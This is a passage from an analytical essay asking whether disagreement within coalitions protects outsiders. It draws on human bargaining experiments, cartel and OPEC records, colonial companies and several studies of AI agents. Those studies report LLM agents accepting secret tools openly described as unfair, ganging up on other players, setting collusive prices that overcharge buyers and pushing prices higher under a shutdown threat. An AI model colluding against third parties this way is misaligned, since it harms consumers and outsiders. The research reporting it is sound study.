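In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) repeated the comparison with 101 students in groups of three and seven. A failed proposal now halved the money to be divided.

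| First-round proposals that failed | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 12% | 25% |
| Unanimity | 26% | 33% |

Buchanan and Tullock expected the cost of unanimity to grow particularly fast as groups got larger, but the gap between the two rules was no wider in the larger groups. The evidence for the gap is also weaker than it looks in the table, because there were only eight sessions and students in the same session influence one another.

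These results support part of the moderation argument. Members with vetoes are harder to satisfy, so a coalition that needs everyone's consent will act later, and some opportunities to harm outsiders may pass before it agrees. But the game contains no outsider, and no proposal could give a member a negative payoff. The students held out for a larger share of the money, so their refusals would have delayed a harmless project as much as a harmful one. The delay was also usually short, since even under unanimity about two-thirds or more of the first-round proposals had enough votes.

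Schwaninger cites an experiment by Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2010) in which several people decided together how much to give to someone with no say in the decision. They gave less on average when they had to reach a consensus than when their proposals were averaged. The least generous member can hold out when consensus is required, whereas averaging gives everyone's generosity some influence.

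### Varying disagreement and harm separately

The sums in all these experiments were small. Participants in Vienna earned about €29 on average for less than two hours, and those in the first Oxford experiment earned about £10. Larger sums might make people more selfish, or make them think harder about the person who loses. The experimenters also assigned most of the roles at random, which may have reminded students that they could easily have been the one without a vote, whereas a company's owners have no such reminder about their customers. The outsiders in most of these games could not organize, complain or retaliate, although real outsiders sometimes can.

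A more serious limitation for the moderation argument is that nearly all the participants wanted the same thing, money. They disagreed about who should get it and, in some cases, about how much to leave for the third person. Members of a company's board or a governing coalition may also disagree about what the money is for, and the moderation argument relies on such disagreements. Bland and Nikiforakis varied the harm to the bystander, and Schwaninger's pairings varied how much the two bargainers cared about the third person, but neither experiment varied how far apart the members' final goals were.

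An experiment could do both. Three group members might each earn money for a cause instead of for themselves. In some groups all three would support the same cause, and in others they would support unrelated causes. An outsider would start with some money and keep all of it if the members failed to agree. Each group would vote, under a unanimity rule, on a plan that gave every member more money for their cause and took nothing, a little or a lot from the outsider. A veto could then spare the outsider a loss, which it could not do in the Tilburg or Vienna experiments.

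If the moderation argument is right, groups with different causes should reject more of the harmful plans than groups with a shared cause. If the objection is right, both kinds of group should approve them about equally often, because every member gains no matter what the others do with their money. The plans that take nothing from the outsider are a necessary control. If groups with different causes rejected these as often as the harmful ones, disagreement would be making them less active in general, not more careful about harm.

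In a further set of groups, the members could support opposing causes, such as the two sides of a campaign. A member might then veto a plan that helped their own side because it helped the other side equally. That would protect the outsider unless the members found a plan that paid for something both sides wanted.

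## Experiments in which AI agents form alliances against others

Researchers have run similar experiments with AI agents, and in some of them the outsiders can lose something. The agents are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The experimenters give them the written rules of a game and ask for a move. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered such agents a secret advantage that worked only if two of them agreed to use it.

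Each game has four players. In Liar's Bar, a card game, players put cards face down and say what they are. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players pick apples in an orchard beside a river. Apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but cleaning it earns no points. Players can also zap a neighbor to freeze them for five turns.

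The secret advantage was either a private message channel or a series of strategic hints, such as advice to leave a partner's bluffs alone and challenge everyone else. The offer openly described this advantage as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted it named a partner, who then received a separate invitation. The alliance required unanimous agreement, so if either refused, nothing changed. The other two players were outsiders and were not told about the alliance.

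Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer.

### What one refusal stopped

In one experiment, the commercial models Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 chose partners from among themselves. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer and usually picked Claude. Claude's refusals directly test what one dissenting member can do.

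| Model and tool | Accepted the offer | Chose Claude as partner | Alliance formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, channel | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, hints | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, channel | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1, hints | 100% | 95% | 5% |

Claude turned down every invitation to form an alliance, and the other three models accepted every invitation they received. Gemini rarely invited Claude, so at least 97 percent of Gemini's invitations led to an alliance.

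Claude's refusals blocked the coalitions only because the two models happened to ask Claude. Each offer was made without knowledge of earlier ones, so GPT-4.1 could not learn that Claude always refused. If it had been able to try again with another player, its second proposal would have succeeded. A proposer that picked partners at random would have asked Claude only a third of the time. One dissenter reliably protects outsiders only if the coalition cannot act without it, and here any two of the four players could act together.

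Claude's refusals may also have had little to do with the outsiders. It also refused the two fair tools that Zeng and Rudzicz offered the models, which every player could use on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted these fair tools, which suggests that it objected to unfairness when it refused others.

Both models were much more willing to accept a neutrally worded offer, which still described access as private and exclusive but left out the word "unfair" and any talk of fighting or eliminating other players. Zeng and Rudzicz later made both kinds of offer to four newer models.

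| Acceptance | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |

The two models that had originally refused did not accept every tool described in neutral language. When Zeng and Rudzicz described two harmless tools in the same neutral way, Qwen2.5-72B accepted neither, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted one 37 percent of the time and never accepted the other. Acceptance among the larger models fell to 16 percent or less when the wording of the offer itself raised ethical concerns.

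In the three-option example, a member who knew about outsiders' losses and gave them enough weight would veto the harmful option. But whoever proposes a plan usually gets to describe it, and has no reason to call it unfair. A member who objects only to harms that somebody points out is therefore a weak safeguard.

### What happened to the other players

Zeng and Rudzicz ran the games with only four small models, all of which had accepted every offer, so the scores don't show how the larger models would have used the tools. The table gives average points per game before and after the alliance began.

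| Game and tool | Allies before | Allies after | Others before | Others after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.3 | 31.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.9 | 21.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Cleanup, hints | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

In Liar's Bar, the allies with a private channel tripled their score. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other, and their challenge rate fell from 98 to 31 percent. The other players' scores hardly changed, since a player in this game can gain points without taking them from another. Zeng and Rudzicz still count the other players as victims, because they averaged 3.1 points with the channel in use and 3.9 at the same stage of games without any tool. But they were already about a point behind before the channel opened, so the channel may not have caused the gap.

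The outsiders in Cleanup lost almost everything. The drop is too large to put down to chance, even with only three runs of each version and games within a run influencing one another, and no similar drop occurred in the runs without a tool. The allies zapped about as often as before, so they had probably stopped zapping each other and concentrated on the other two, who could not pick apples or clean while frozen.

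The allies gained almost nothing. Before the channel opened, the future outsiders had spent 31 percent of their actions cleaning the river, while the future allies had spent 3 percent. When the outsiders stopped cleaning, the allies did not take over. The allies had fewer rivals for the apples, but there were probably fewer apples too, and the four players together scored about half as much as before. Similarly, the joint venture in the Canadian bargaining experiment lowered the third player's earnings without significantly raising its own.

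An ally who foresaw this would have had a selfish reason to leave the outsiders alone, because their work kept the orchard growing. A coalition that depends on outsiders' labor may therefore treat them better than one that does not, but only if its members understand that they depend on it. The coalition might also find ways to keep the outsiders working while still taking the apples.

### High prices without an agreement

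The allies had to agree before they could use the tool, so any of them could refuse. Sellers can impose a cost on buyers without a joint decision, in which case there is no proposal to veto.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents set prices for competing firms in runs of 300 periods. The agents saw both firms' past prices and their own sales and profits, but could not send messages. They were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should cooperate or avoid price wars.

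With a production cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is 1.47. At that price, neither firm can earn more in the current period by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Agents using GPT-4 consistently charged more than the competitive price. In one version, the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, and prices averaged 1.69. In another, the instructions repeated that profit came first. Prices were higher still, sometimes above the monopoly level, and the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When the two firms had different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price.

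In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and combined profits were about 22 percent above the competitive level. The researchers point out that two merchants could each hand their pricing to such an agent in good faith and end up overcharging their customers.

Fish and colleagues also found signs that the agents punished each other for price cuts. An agent tended to lower its price after its competitor did. Few sentences in the agents' written plans mentioned price wars, but over 90 percent of those that did were about avoiding them. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into an agent's plans, its price rose by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. This small effect shows that worries about price wars can keep prices up.

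### Testing whether anyone punishes a cheat

A cartel depends on the threat of punishment. If two firms charge a high price, each can usually gain by undercutting the other, unless the other will respond in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that high prices alone cannot show whether this threat exists. Prices that move together cannot show it either, because a firm that cares only about today's profit will also lower its price somewhat when its competitor does. They instructed one model to consider only the current period, so it had no reason to punish, and its prices still followed its rival's in the way that Fish and colleagues had taken as a sign of punishment.

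In their own test, Tran and Yu force a firm to cheat. They copy a running market, including each agent's notes and the random numbers that will shape its next answers. In the copy, they make one firm cut its price for a single period, and then they let both markets continue. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the cheating firm drops to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. A firm that maximized its current profit would match only about 30 to 45 percent of the cut. Tran and Yu also check whether the cheating firm ends up earning more than it does in the original market.

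Of nine pricing agents tested with instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating, matching a 10 percent price cut in full. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Other agents also wrote about price wars or retaliation, but none retaliated.

Some agents charged high prices because they followed crude rules of thumb. Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts in the market by ten, as if the firms had switched to a smaller currency unit. This should make no difference to a firm that weighs its competitor's reactions, but it changed most agents' prices relative to the competitive level.

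Tran and Yu then trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, in this case profit. They trained it against three kinds of opponent, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first run for each kind of opponent.

| Opponent in training | Price charged (cost = 1) | Profit compared with competition | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut on the cheat |
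|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | About the same | None | No clear effect |
| A firm that copied its last price | 2.00 | 1.50 times | None | Gains |
| A firm that often undercut it | 2.00 | 1.49 times | Full match | Loses |

Buyers pay 2.00 in both of the last two cases, about 36 percent more than the competitive price. In one case, each firm would lose by undercutting the other. In the other case, each firm could gain by undercutting, but neither does, because the agent learned never to cut its price after training against an opponent that copied every cut. The two firms never agreed to that price, and nobody enforces it.

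Enforcement was also fragile. Tran and Yu trained nine agents against the undercutting opponent. When paired with copies of themselves, four enforced a high price, two of them only narrowly. Another three charged high prices, but a 10 percent cut was profitable. The last two undercut their copies. With so few runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. Even in the pairs that enforced a high price, cuts of up to 5 percent were generally profitable.

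What might help the buyers depends on whether firms enforce the high price. If nobody enforces it, it should collapse once one firm tries a lower price, so a new competitor that tries many prices could be enough. If a rival matches every cut, a firm seeking only profit would have no reason to cut its price, but a conscientious seller could still do so for the buyers' sake. The rival would follow, and buyers would pay less at both firms. The seller would earn less profit but would not need anyone's consent. Under a unanimity rule, however, a conscientious member could not repair an existing harm if another member objected.

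Firms in different businesses can also jointly harm consumers without agreeing to do so. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study by Affonso in which online platforms and the sellers on them separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. The strategies complemented each other, and consumers were worse off.

### When the sellers can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested whether letting sellers communicate makes buyers worse off. Five AI buyers and five AI sellers posted offers in a market over 30 rounds. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so a price of $90 split the gain evenly. In half of the 20 sessions, the sellers could message one another.

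Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. Their average sale price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 when they could not talk. But they earned less in total, about $451 instead of $613. Dividing these totals by the profit on an average sale suggests that they sold roughly 40 lots instead of 80. If so, most of the harm to buyers came from sales that never happened, each of which would have created $20 of value for buyer and seller to share. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both prices and profits, so the experiment does not establish that talking lowered profits, but there is no sign that it raised them either.

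Agrawal and colleagues also added a message in which each seller's chief executive threatened to shut the agent down if its profit margins were too low. The average sale price rose to $96.26, well outside the range of uncertainty for sellers without the message. Total profit was about $378, again with a wide range of uncertainty. The more strongly the sellers' instructions emphasized margins, the more buyers paid, though the companies may have gained nothing.

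### Where the shared goal came from

Fish and colleagues, Tran and Yu, and Agrawal and colleagues all told the sellers in their markets to maximize profit, and Zeng and Rudzicz told the players in their games to maximize their points. So these experiments, like most of those with people, do not test coalitions whose members have different final goals.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested what happened when they removed the instruction to maximize. Eight of the twelve models, the ones that anyone can download, accepted the unfair tools exactly as often as before. Gemini accepted both tools every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused. GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, but its acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24 percent for the hints and 68 percent for the channel. In a separate set of 20 offers without the instruction, GPT-4.1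 refused 18 times and mentioned fairness in every refusal. When told to maximize, it had also often acknowledged the unfairness but accepted anyway.

For two of the models, the instruction itself seems to have outweighed a concern about fairness that they would otherwise have acted on. The others behaved much the same without the instruction, but they may still have been pursuing points, because the rules and scoring system remained in the prompt.

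A few of the experiments mixed different kinds of agents. Agrawal and colleagues combined sellers running on GPT-4.1 with sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The mixed groups earned about $638, compared with $603 for GPT-4.1 alone and $536 for Claude alone, although these ranges also overlap. Tran and Yu mention a 2026 study by Keppo and colleagues in which agents colluded less when they differed. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models agents that differ in ability, but each judges a coalition by its value per member, so harm to outsiders does not count. Agents that differ in ability or run on different models can still share a goal, and the sellers in the mixed groups all pursued profit.

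Cleanup would be a good setting for testing allies with different final goals. Suppose one ally wanted apples and the other wanted a clean river for its own sake. If outsiders did most of the cleaning, freezing them would make the river dirtier, so the second ally should veto it. If the outsiders only picked apples, freezing them would help the first ally without affecting the second. The moderation argument predicts a veto in the first case but gives no reason to expect one in the second, even though the allies' goals are just as different.

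## What the records of cartels show

Cartels are the best-measured coalitions of rivals. Their members would like to take each other's customers, yet they agree to stop competing. Courts, competition authorities and historians have recorded what cartels agreed on, how long the agreements lasted and what buyers paid. Most cartels consist of firms that all want profit, so their records are mainly evidence on whether quarrels over shares protect outsiders. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a better test of what happens when final goals conflict, because its members are governments, some of them enemies.

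### Contracts from a country where cartels were legal

Finland began registering cartels in 1959 and allowed most of them until 1993. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018), in *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, used the register to study 898 of them. Illegal cartels avoid writing down their plans, so the Finnish files give an unusually full picture of what rivals agree to when they can do so openly. The contracts were not much use in court, though. People who had worked at the competition authority could remember only one lawsuit over a cartel contract, so members had to police one another, as members of illegal cartels do.

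A cartel can raise profits by fixing prices, which may include agreeing on discounts and delivery terms. It can also set quotas that limit how much each member may produce or sell, or divide the market so that each member has its own territory, customers or products.

| What the cartel agreed on | Manufacturing (364 cartels) | Other sectors (534 cartels) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 23% | 62% |
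| Dividing the market only | 53% | 9% |
| Quotas, with or without prices | 16% | 3% |
| Prices and dividing the market | 4% | 15% |

The remaining cartels had none of these clauses, but they often bought supplies or marketed their products together. Hyytinen and colleagues also recorded how the members of 108 nationwide manufacturing cartels governed themselves. The table below leaves out a few cartels that did both price fixing and market division, or neither.

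| Share of contracts with a clause on | Prices only | Dividing the market only | Quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring one another | 20% | 12% | 63% |
| What to do when a member cheats | 2% | 0% | 53% |
| Fines | 9% | 6% | 47% |
| Settling disputes | 33% | 76% | 89% |
| Voting | 62% | 18% | 58% |

Quotas needed the most supervision, because every member could gain by selling more than its share. Plywood makers had to report their sales, deliveries and production twice a month, and an auditor checked the reports twice a year. In the glass cartel, a committee could order a member to cut production or close a plant temporarily, with compensation. Thirteen makers of wooden houses formed a quota cartel in 1955 and had to reset the quotas as their number fell to three by 1975. The lysine producers' agreement was one of the more demanding kinds because it fixed both prices and volumes.

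Of the 108 contracts, 44 percent had a voting procedure. The number of votes a member had generally depended on its size, measured by production, sales, quota or wages. Hyytinen and colleagues report no rule that gave each member a veto. In the cartels that voted, as in Locke's political community, members chose to join but could then be outvoted. An outvoted member could still stop complying, since a court was unlikely to make it comply.

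### Dividing a market

Cartel members who divide a market into territories settle their shares in advance. Each can then raise its price in its own territory without asking the others.

Suppose two identical firms sell throughout a country, under the same assumptions as the six firms in the earlier example, where a monopoly would earn 100. If they compete, each earns 44.4. If they divide the country in half, each has a monopoly in its half and earns 50, a gain of 5.6. Their customers pay prices 50 percent higher, and buyers lose 38.9 in total, counting both the higher payments and the purchases they give up. The deal itself gives neither firm a reason to object, but by the earlier rule a firm would refuse it if it gave buyers' losses a weight of more than one-seventh.

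Finland's two cement producers made an agreement of this kind. The smaller took an area stretching north from around Helsinki, and the larger took most of the rest, which it could supply cheaply by lake and sea. Their market shares stayed stable for years. The larger producer said the areas resulted from customers' choices, which depended largely on transport costs. If that fully explains the division, the agreement cost buyers little, but the firms would also have had little reason to make it.

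In another case, one of two plywood-box makers stopped making boxes and promised not to return for 15 years. The other paid it a royalty on box revenue as a side payment for leaving the market. The firms told the registry that this did not create a monopoly in plywood boxes.

Most market-dividing cartels had only two members, and few had members who monitored each other. In an online summary of an earlier version of the study, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen add that price-fixing cartels changed their contracts more often than market-dividing ones. Market division also became more common, rising from 24 percent of the manufacturing cartels registered before 1970 to 74 percent of those registered in the 1980s. Members who divided a market had much less left to decide together, but this did not end all disagreement, since three-quarters of the detailed contracts had a way of settling disputes.

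A poor method of sharing can waste a cartel's gains without helping buyers much. Norwegian cement makers fixed prices and divided domestic sales according to each member's production capacity. This gave every member a reason to build more capacity than it needed, and Hyytinen and colleagues mention that overinvestment got the cartel into trouble. According to research cited in Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a joint sales agency exported the extra cement to protect the price at home, rather than selling it to Norwegian buyers for less.

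### What buyers pay

A cartel's overcharge is the percentage by which its price exceeds the competitive price. Nobody can observe the competitive price while a cartel is operating, so researchers have to estimate it. The lysine producers raised their price by 50 percent from 70 cents after the meeting in Mexico City, but the overcharge was 50 percent only if 70 cents was a normal competitive price. If a price war had pushed the price unusually low before the meeting, the overcharge was smaller.

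The economist John Connor has collected overcharge estimates for more than a thousand cartels from books, journals, government reports and newspapers. Boyer and Kotchoni (2015) reanalyzed 1,119 of these cases in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*. The average overcharge is 45.5 percent and the median is 23 percent. Connor and Lande had used an earlier version of the collection to argue that penalties are too low, because US sentencing guidelines assume an overcharge of only 10 percent.

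Boyer and Kotchoni doubt the average estimate of how much cartels raise prices. The estimates run from zero to 1,800 percent, and among cartels that raised prices at all, leaving out the highest 5 percent of estimates lowers the average from 49 to 32 percent. In about a third of the cases, nobody had proved or admitted that the firms were guilty. Some estimates only compare prices before and during the cartel, so they include price increases with other causes, such as more expensive raw materials.

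To correct for this, Boyer and Kotchoni separate the features of each cartel, such as its duration and location, from the features of each estimate, such as its method and type of publication. They then remove the part of the overcharge they attribute to the estimate. After this correction, the average overcharge is 15.5 percent and the median is 16 percent.

| Figure used | Price if competition would give $100 | Overpayment in $100 million of cartel sales |
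|---|---|---|
| Corrected average | $115 | $13.4 million |
| Connor's median | $123 | $18.7 million |
| Connor's average | $145 | $31.3 million |

To correct the average, Boyer and Kotchoni fit their final model only to estimates of 49 percent or less, which they consider the most reliable, and adjust statistically for leaving out the rest. If many of the very high estimates are right, the corrected average may be too low. Most of the dispute is about how far to trust those high estimates. The medians are much closer together than the averages, so a typical cartel probably raises prices by something like a sixth to a quarter.

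About 7 percent of the estimates are zero, so some cartels apparently achieved nothing. Internal quarrels may explain some of these failures, but the estimates do not include the reasons. They also leave out the losses of people who stopped buying because of the higher price.

### How long cartels last and why they end

Levenstein and Suslow reviewed many earlier studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and some survived for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

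These cartels sometimes ended because of cheating, but most often because of new competitors or bargaining problems. The bargaining problems arose when conditions changed and members had to revise their agreement. They are good evidence for the moderation argument, because they are disagreements among members, and buyers benefit when they end a cartel. But members can learn to handle them. In some industries firms formed one cartel after another, and the later ones lasted longer. The threat from new competitors, however, tends to grow over time, because outsiders have longer to respond to the high price.

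*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow 2010) examined 81 international cartels that authorities in the United States or the European Union had convicted since 1990. Half lasted at least seven years. Almost 80 percent ended when the authorities intervened, and about one-sixth broke up before any intervention. Six of these early breakups were mainly due to cheating, and the others to the growth of outside competitors. In the vitamin B6 market, for example, Chinese producers increased their share from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel ended the following year. Members of many other cartels cheated occasionally without ending the agreement.

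These figures probably understate the role of internal disputes. Since 1993, the United States has offered automatic amnesty to the first cartel member that confesses before an investigation begins, and the European Union has a similar policy. A dissatisfied member can therefore end the cartel by reporting it. Shell asked for amnesty over a wax cartel in March 2005, the month after members meeting in Hamburg failed to agree on prices. Levenstein and Suslow count such cases as antitrust intervention, although a dispute may have come first.

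Profit seems to have influenced such confessions more than conscience did. Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company already in legal trouble over vitamins, told the authorities about a cartel in methionine but not about one in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto refused to join it. The two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the entire world market.

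About a third of the 81 cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of what the cartel had planned, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against cheats were more likely to collapse. Levenstein and Suslow write, "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Retaliation might destroy agreements, or it might be more common in cartels that are already failing. Either way, side payments seem to have dealt with disagreement better than threats did.

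All this evidence depends on which cartels researchers can see. A cartel that fails within months may never attract the authorities' attention, so samples of convicted cartels probably make the typical one look too durable. The best-hidden cartels may also be missing, which would have the opposite effect. Rivals who quarrel too much to form a cartel leave no conviction to study, yet these are the cases in which disagreement protects buyers best. The Finnish register avoids some of these problems because nobody had to catch the firms breaking the law. But it includes only industries in which firms formed a cartel, so it cannot show how often rivals tried and failed.

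### Enemies inside OPEC

Levenstein and Suslow leave OPEC out of their studies because governments want more than profit, including economic stability and political influence. These other goals are a reason to examine OPEC when assessing the moderation argument.

OPEC's statute (2012) gives each full member one vote and requires all of them to agree on every decision of its conference, except procedural ones. A member can also object within 30 days after a meeting. In the statute, members promise due regard for "an efficient, economic and regular supply of petroleum to consuming nations", but those nations have no vote. A new full member must export a substantial amount of oil and have "fundamentally similar interests" to the existing members. So only governments that gain from expensive oil can veto a plan to raise its price.

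Iran and Iraq, two of OPEC's founding members, were at war from 1980 to 1988, and both stayed in OPEC throughout. In March 1983 they accepted an agreement that limited the members' total output and gave Iran a quota of 2.4 million barrels a day and Iraq 1.2 million. During the war, OPEC set up a ministerial council to enforce discipline on production and prices. *OPEC MEC Resolution*, a text printed in the oil-industry newsletter MEES, calls for "complete internal transparency" about members' oil sales. If OPEC's conference followed its voting rule, neither Iran nor Iraq objected.

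Iraq wanted an OPEC quota as large as Iran's, and Iran refused. In 1986 the other members settled on production limits that did not bind Iraq. The members did not all accept a deal until November 1988, after the ceasefire in the Iran-Iraq War, when they gave the two countries equal quotas.

Both governments were spending oil money on fighting each other, so this resembles the proposed experiment in which members support opposing causes. Suppose each government counts a dollar for its enemy as a loss of $k$ dollars to itself. With the 1983 quotas, a price rise of one dollar a barrel brings in $2.4 million a day for Iran and $1.2 million for Iraq. In millions of dollars, its value to each is

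$$\text{Iran: } 2.4 - 1.2k, \qquad \text{Iraq: } 1.2 - 2.4k.$$

Iran gains if $k$ is below 2, but Iraq gains only if $k$ is below 0.5. With equal quotas, both gain if $k$ is below 1. Hostility therefore gave Iraq an extra reason to insist on equality, but only strong enough hostility would have turned Iraq against higher prices. Hostility also makes shares harder to negotiate, because a country that gives up a barrel of its quota to the other loses money and also helps an enemy.

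For several years Saudi Arabia held up the price of oil by cutting its own output while other OPEC members exceeded their quotas. When it stopped, the price fell by more than half in 1986. Buyers benefited from the members' failure to share the cuts, though none of the members had intended to help them.

### The United Arab Emirates leaves

On 1 May 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) left OPEC after 58 years. Cook's *Why the UAE Walked Out on OPEC*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the UAE's government had long objected to the quotas and had been considering leaving since about the time Qatar left in 2019. The government believed that OPEC's decisions favored Saudi Arabia, and it could not use its veto to get a larger quota.

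Relations between the two countries had also broken down. In late 2025 they backed opposing sides in Yemen, and Saudi Arabia bombed the UAE's allies and military equipment at the port of Mukalla. Then, during the US-Israeli war with Iran in 2026, Iran attacked both countries. They briefly drew together, but soon disagreed about what to demand in a settlement. Cook thinks politics drove the UAE's decision to leave, but that it would have stayed if its leaders had not also expected to gain economically.

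The UAE announced its exit from OPEC on a Tuesday and left that Friday. Under OPEC's 2012 statute, a withdrawal takes effect at the start of the next calendar year, so either the rule had changed or OPEC could not enforce it. The UAE had quarrelled with Saudi Arabia over quotas and regional influence. None of the other eleven members had shown any sign of leaving, including Saudi Arabia and Iran, although Iran had just attacked Saudi Arabia.

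OPEC can be read as strong evidence for the objection to the moderation argument. Governments that were bombing each other stayed in an organization whose purpose is to coordinate oil policy, and they agreed to some limits on output. Their conflicting aims did not lead any of them to defend oil buyers. OPEC can also be read as evidence that quarrels limit what members can do together, since members ignored quotas, refused them or left. Both readings can be true, because disagreement over shares can weaken a coalition that all its members still want to keep. Buyers then pay less than they would if the members trusted one another.

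How much less depends on how much, if at all, OPEC moves prices. In *What drives OPEC production policy?*, Roeben treats OPEC's control of much of the world's oil supply as generally accepted, and finds that OPEC's own demand forecasts were the main influence on its production policies from 2019 to 2022. A cartel cutting output to keep prices up would behave this way, but producers acting separately might also pump less when they expect to sell less. According to an encyclopedia article on EncycloReader, which is weaker evidence, members keep their commitments only when they would have produced the same amount anyway, and OPEC does not punish those who cheat.

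If that is right, Iran and Iraq gave up very little by staying in OPEC, and their cooperation did little harm to buyers. The UAE's output after its exit is a partial test of this. If it rises well above the old quota and stays there, the quota was probably holding it back. If it hardly changes, the quota may have mattered less than one would expect from the arguments about it, although war damage or disrupted shipping could also keep output down.

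## Colonial companies and imperial coalitions

Oil buyers can at least use less oil, but people living where a colonial company expanded rarely had such a choice, because the company had soldiers. As in OPEC, the members of these coalitions were often bitter rivals, but here outsiders lost their land, freedom or lives.

### Six cities and the nutmeg islands

In the 1590s merchants from several Dutch cities sent fleets to Asia for spices, bidding against each other there and undercutting each other at home. The statesman Johan van Oldenbarnevelt pressed them to merge, and in 1602 the Dutch government chartered the United East India Company (VOC, from its Dutch initials). The charter gave it a monopoly of Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and the right to make treaties, build forts and keep soldiers.

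The company's members were six city chambers, each with its own ships and warehouses. The smaller chambers feared Amsterdam, which had raised more than half the capital, so the charter fixed each chamber's share of the business and of the seats on the central board.

| Chamber | Share of the business | Seats on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1/2 | 8 |
| Zeeland | 1/4 | 4 |
| Delft, Rotterdam, Hoorn, Enkhuizen | 1/16 each | 1 each |
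| Rotating among all but Amsterdam | – | 1 |

The board decided by majority, so Amsterdam, with 8 of the 17 votes, always needed one ally. No chamber had a veto, but the rule protected the smaller cities from the largest, though it did nothing for people in Asia. Because the chambers' shares were fixed, a project that raised the company's total profit benefited all six, however much they distrusted each other.

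One such project was a monopoly of nutmeg, which then grew only on the Banda Islands in what is now eastern Indonesia. The Dutch got some village leaders to sign contracts promising to sell only to them. The Bandanese went on trading with Asian and English merchants, who brought the food and cloth they needed. In 1609 a Dutch fleet began building a fort there, and the islanders killed its commander, Pieter Verhoeff, and about 40 of his men.

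Some of the company's own officials objected to forcing the monopoly on the islanders. Laurens Reael, the governor-general in Asia, and Admiral Steven van der Hagen argued for milder treatment, but they were employees and had no vote on the board. Reael resigned, and the directors replaced him with Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who favored conquest.

Competition from the English East India Company had also given the Bandanese some protection, since the English bought their nutmeg and gave them some help against the Dutch. In 1619 the two companies agreed to share the trade. The English would get a third of the region's spices and pay a third of the cost of the forts. The partnership worked badly, but no English fleet came to defend the islands when Coen invaded in 1621.

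Coen's troops, who included Japanese mercenaries, burned villages, executed dozens of leaders and besieged the people who fled to the hills. A common estimate is that about 14,000 of the islands' roughly 15,000 people died, fled or became slaves. There had been no census, and nobody knows how many of the missing escaped to other islands. The company divided the land into plantations for Dutch tenants, who used slave labor and had to sell their nutmeg to the company at a fixed price. The company kept the islands, although its directors later told Coen that they would have preferred gentler methods.

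### Leopold and his investors

The Congo Free State was the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908. He was short of money to run it, so in 1892 he granted large areas of forest to private companies. One of them, the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company (Abir), received the exclusive right to collect rubber in the basin of two northern rivers. The State supplied guns and soldiers, and the investors supplied capital.

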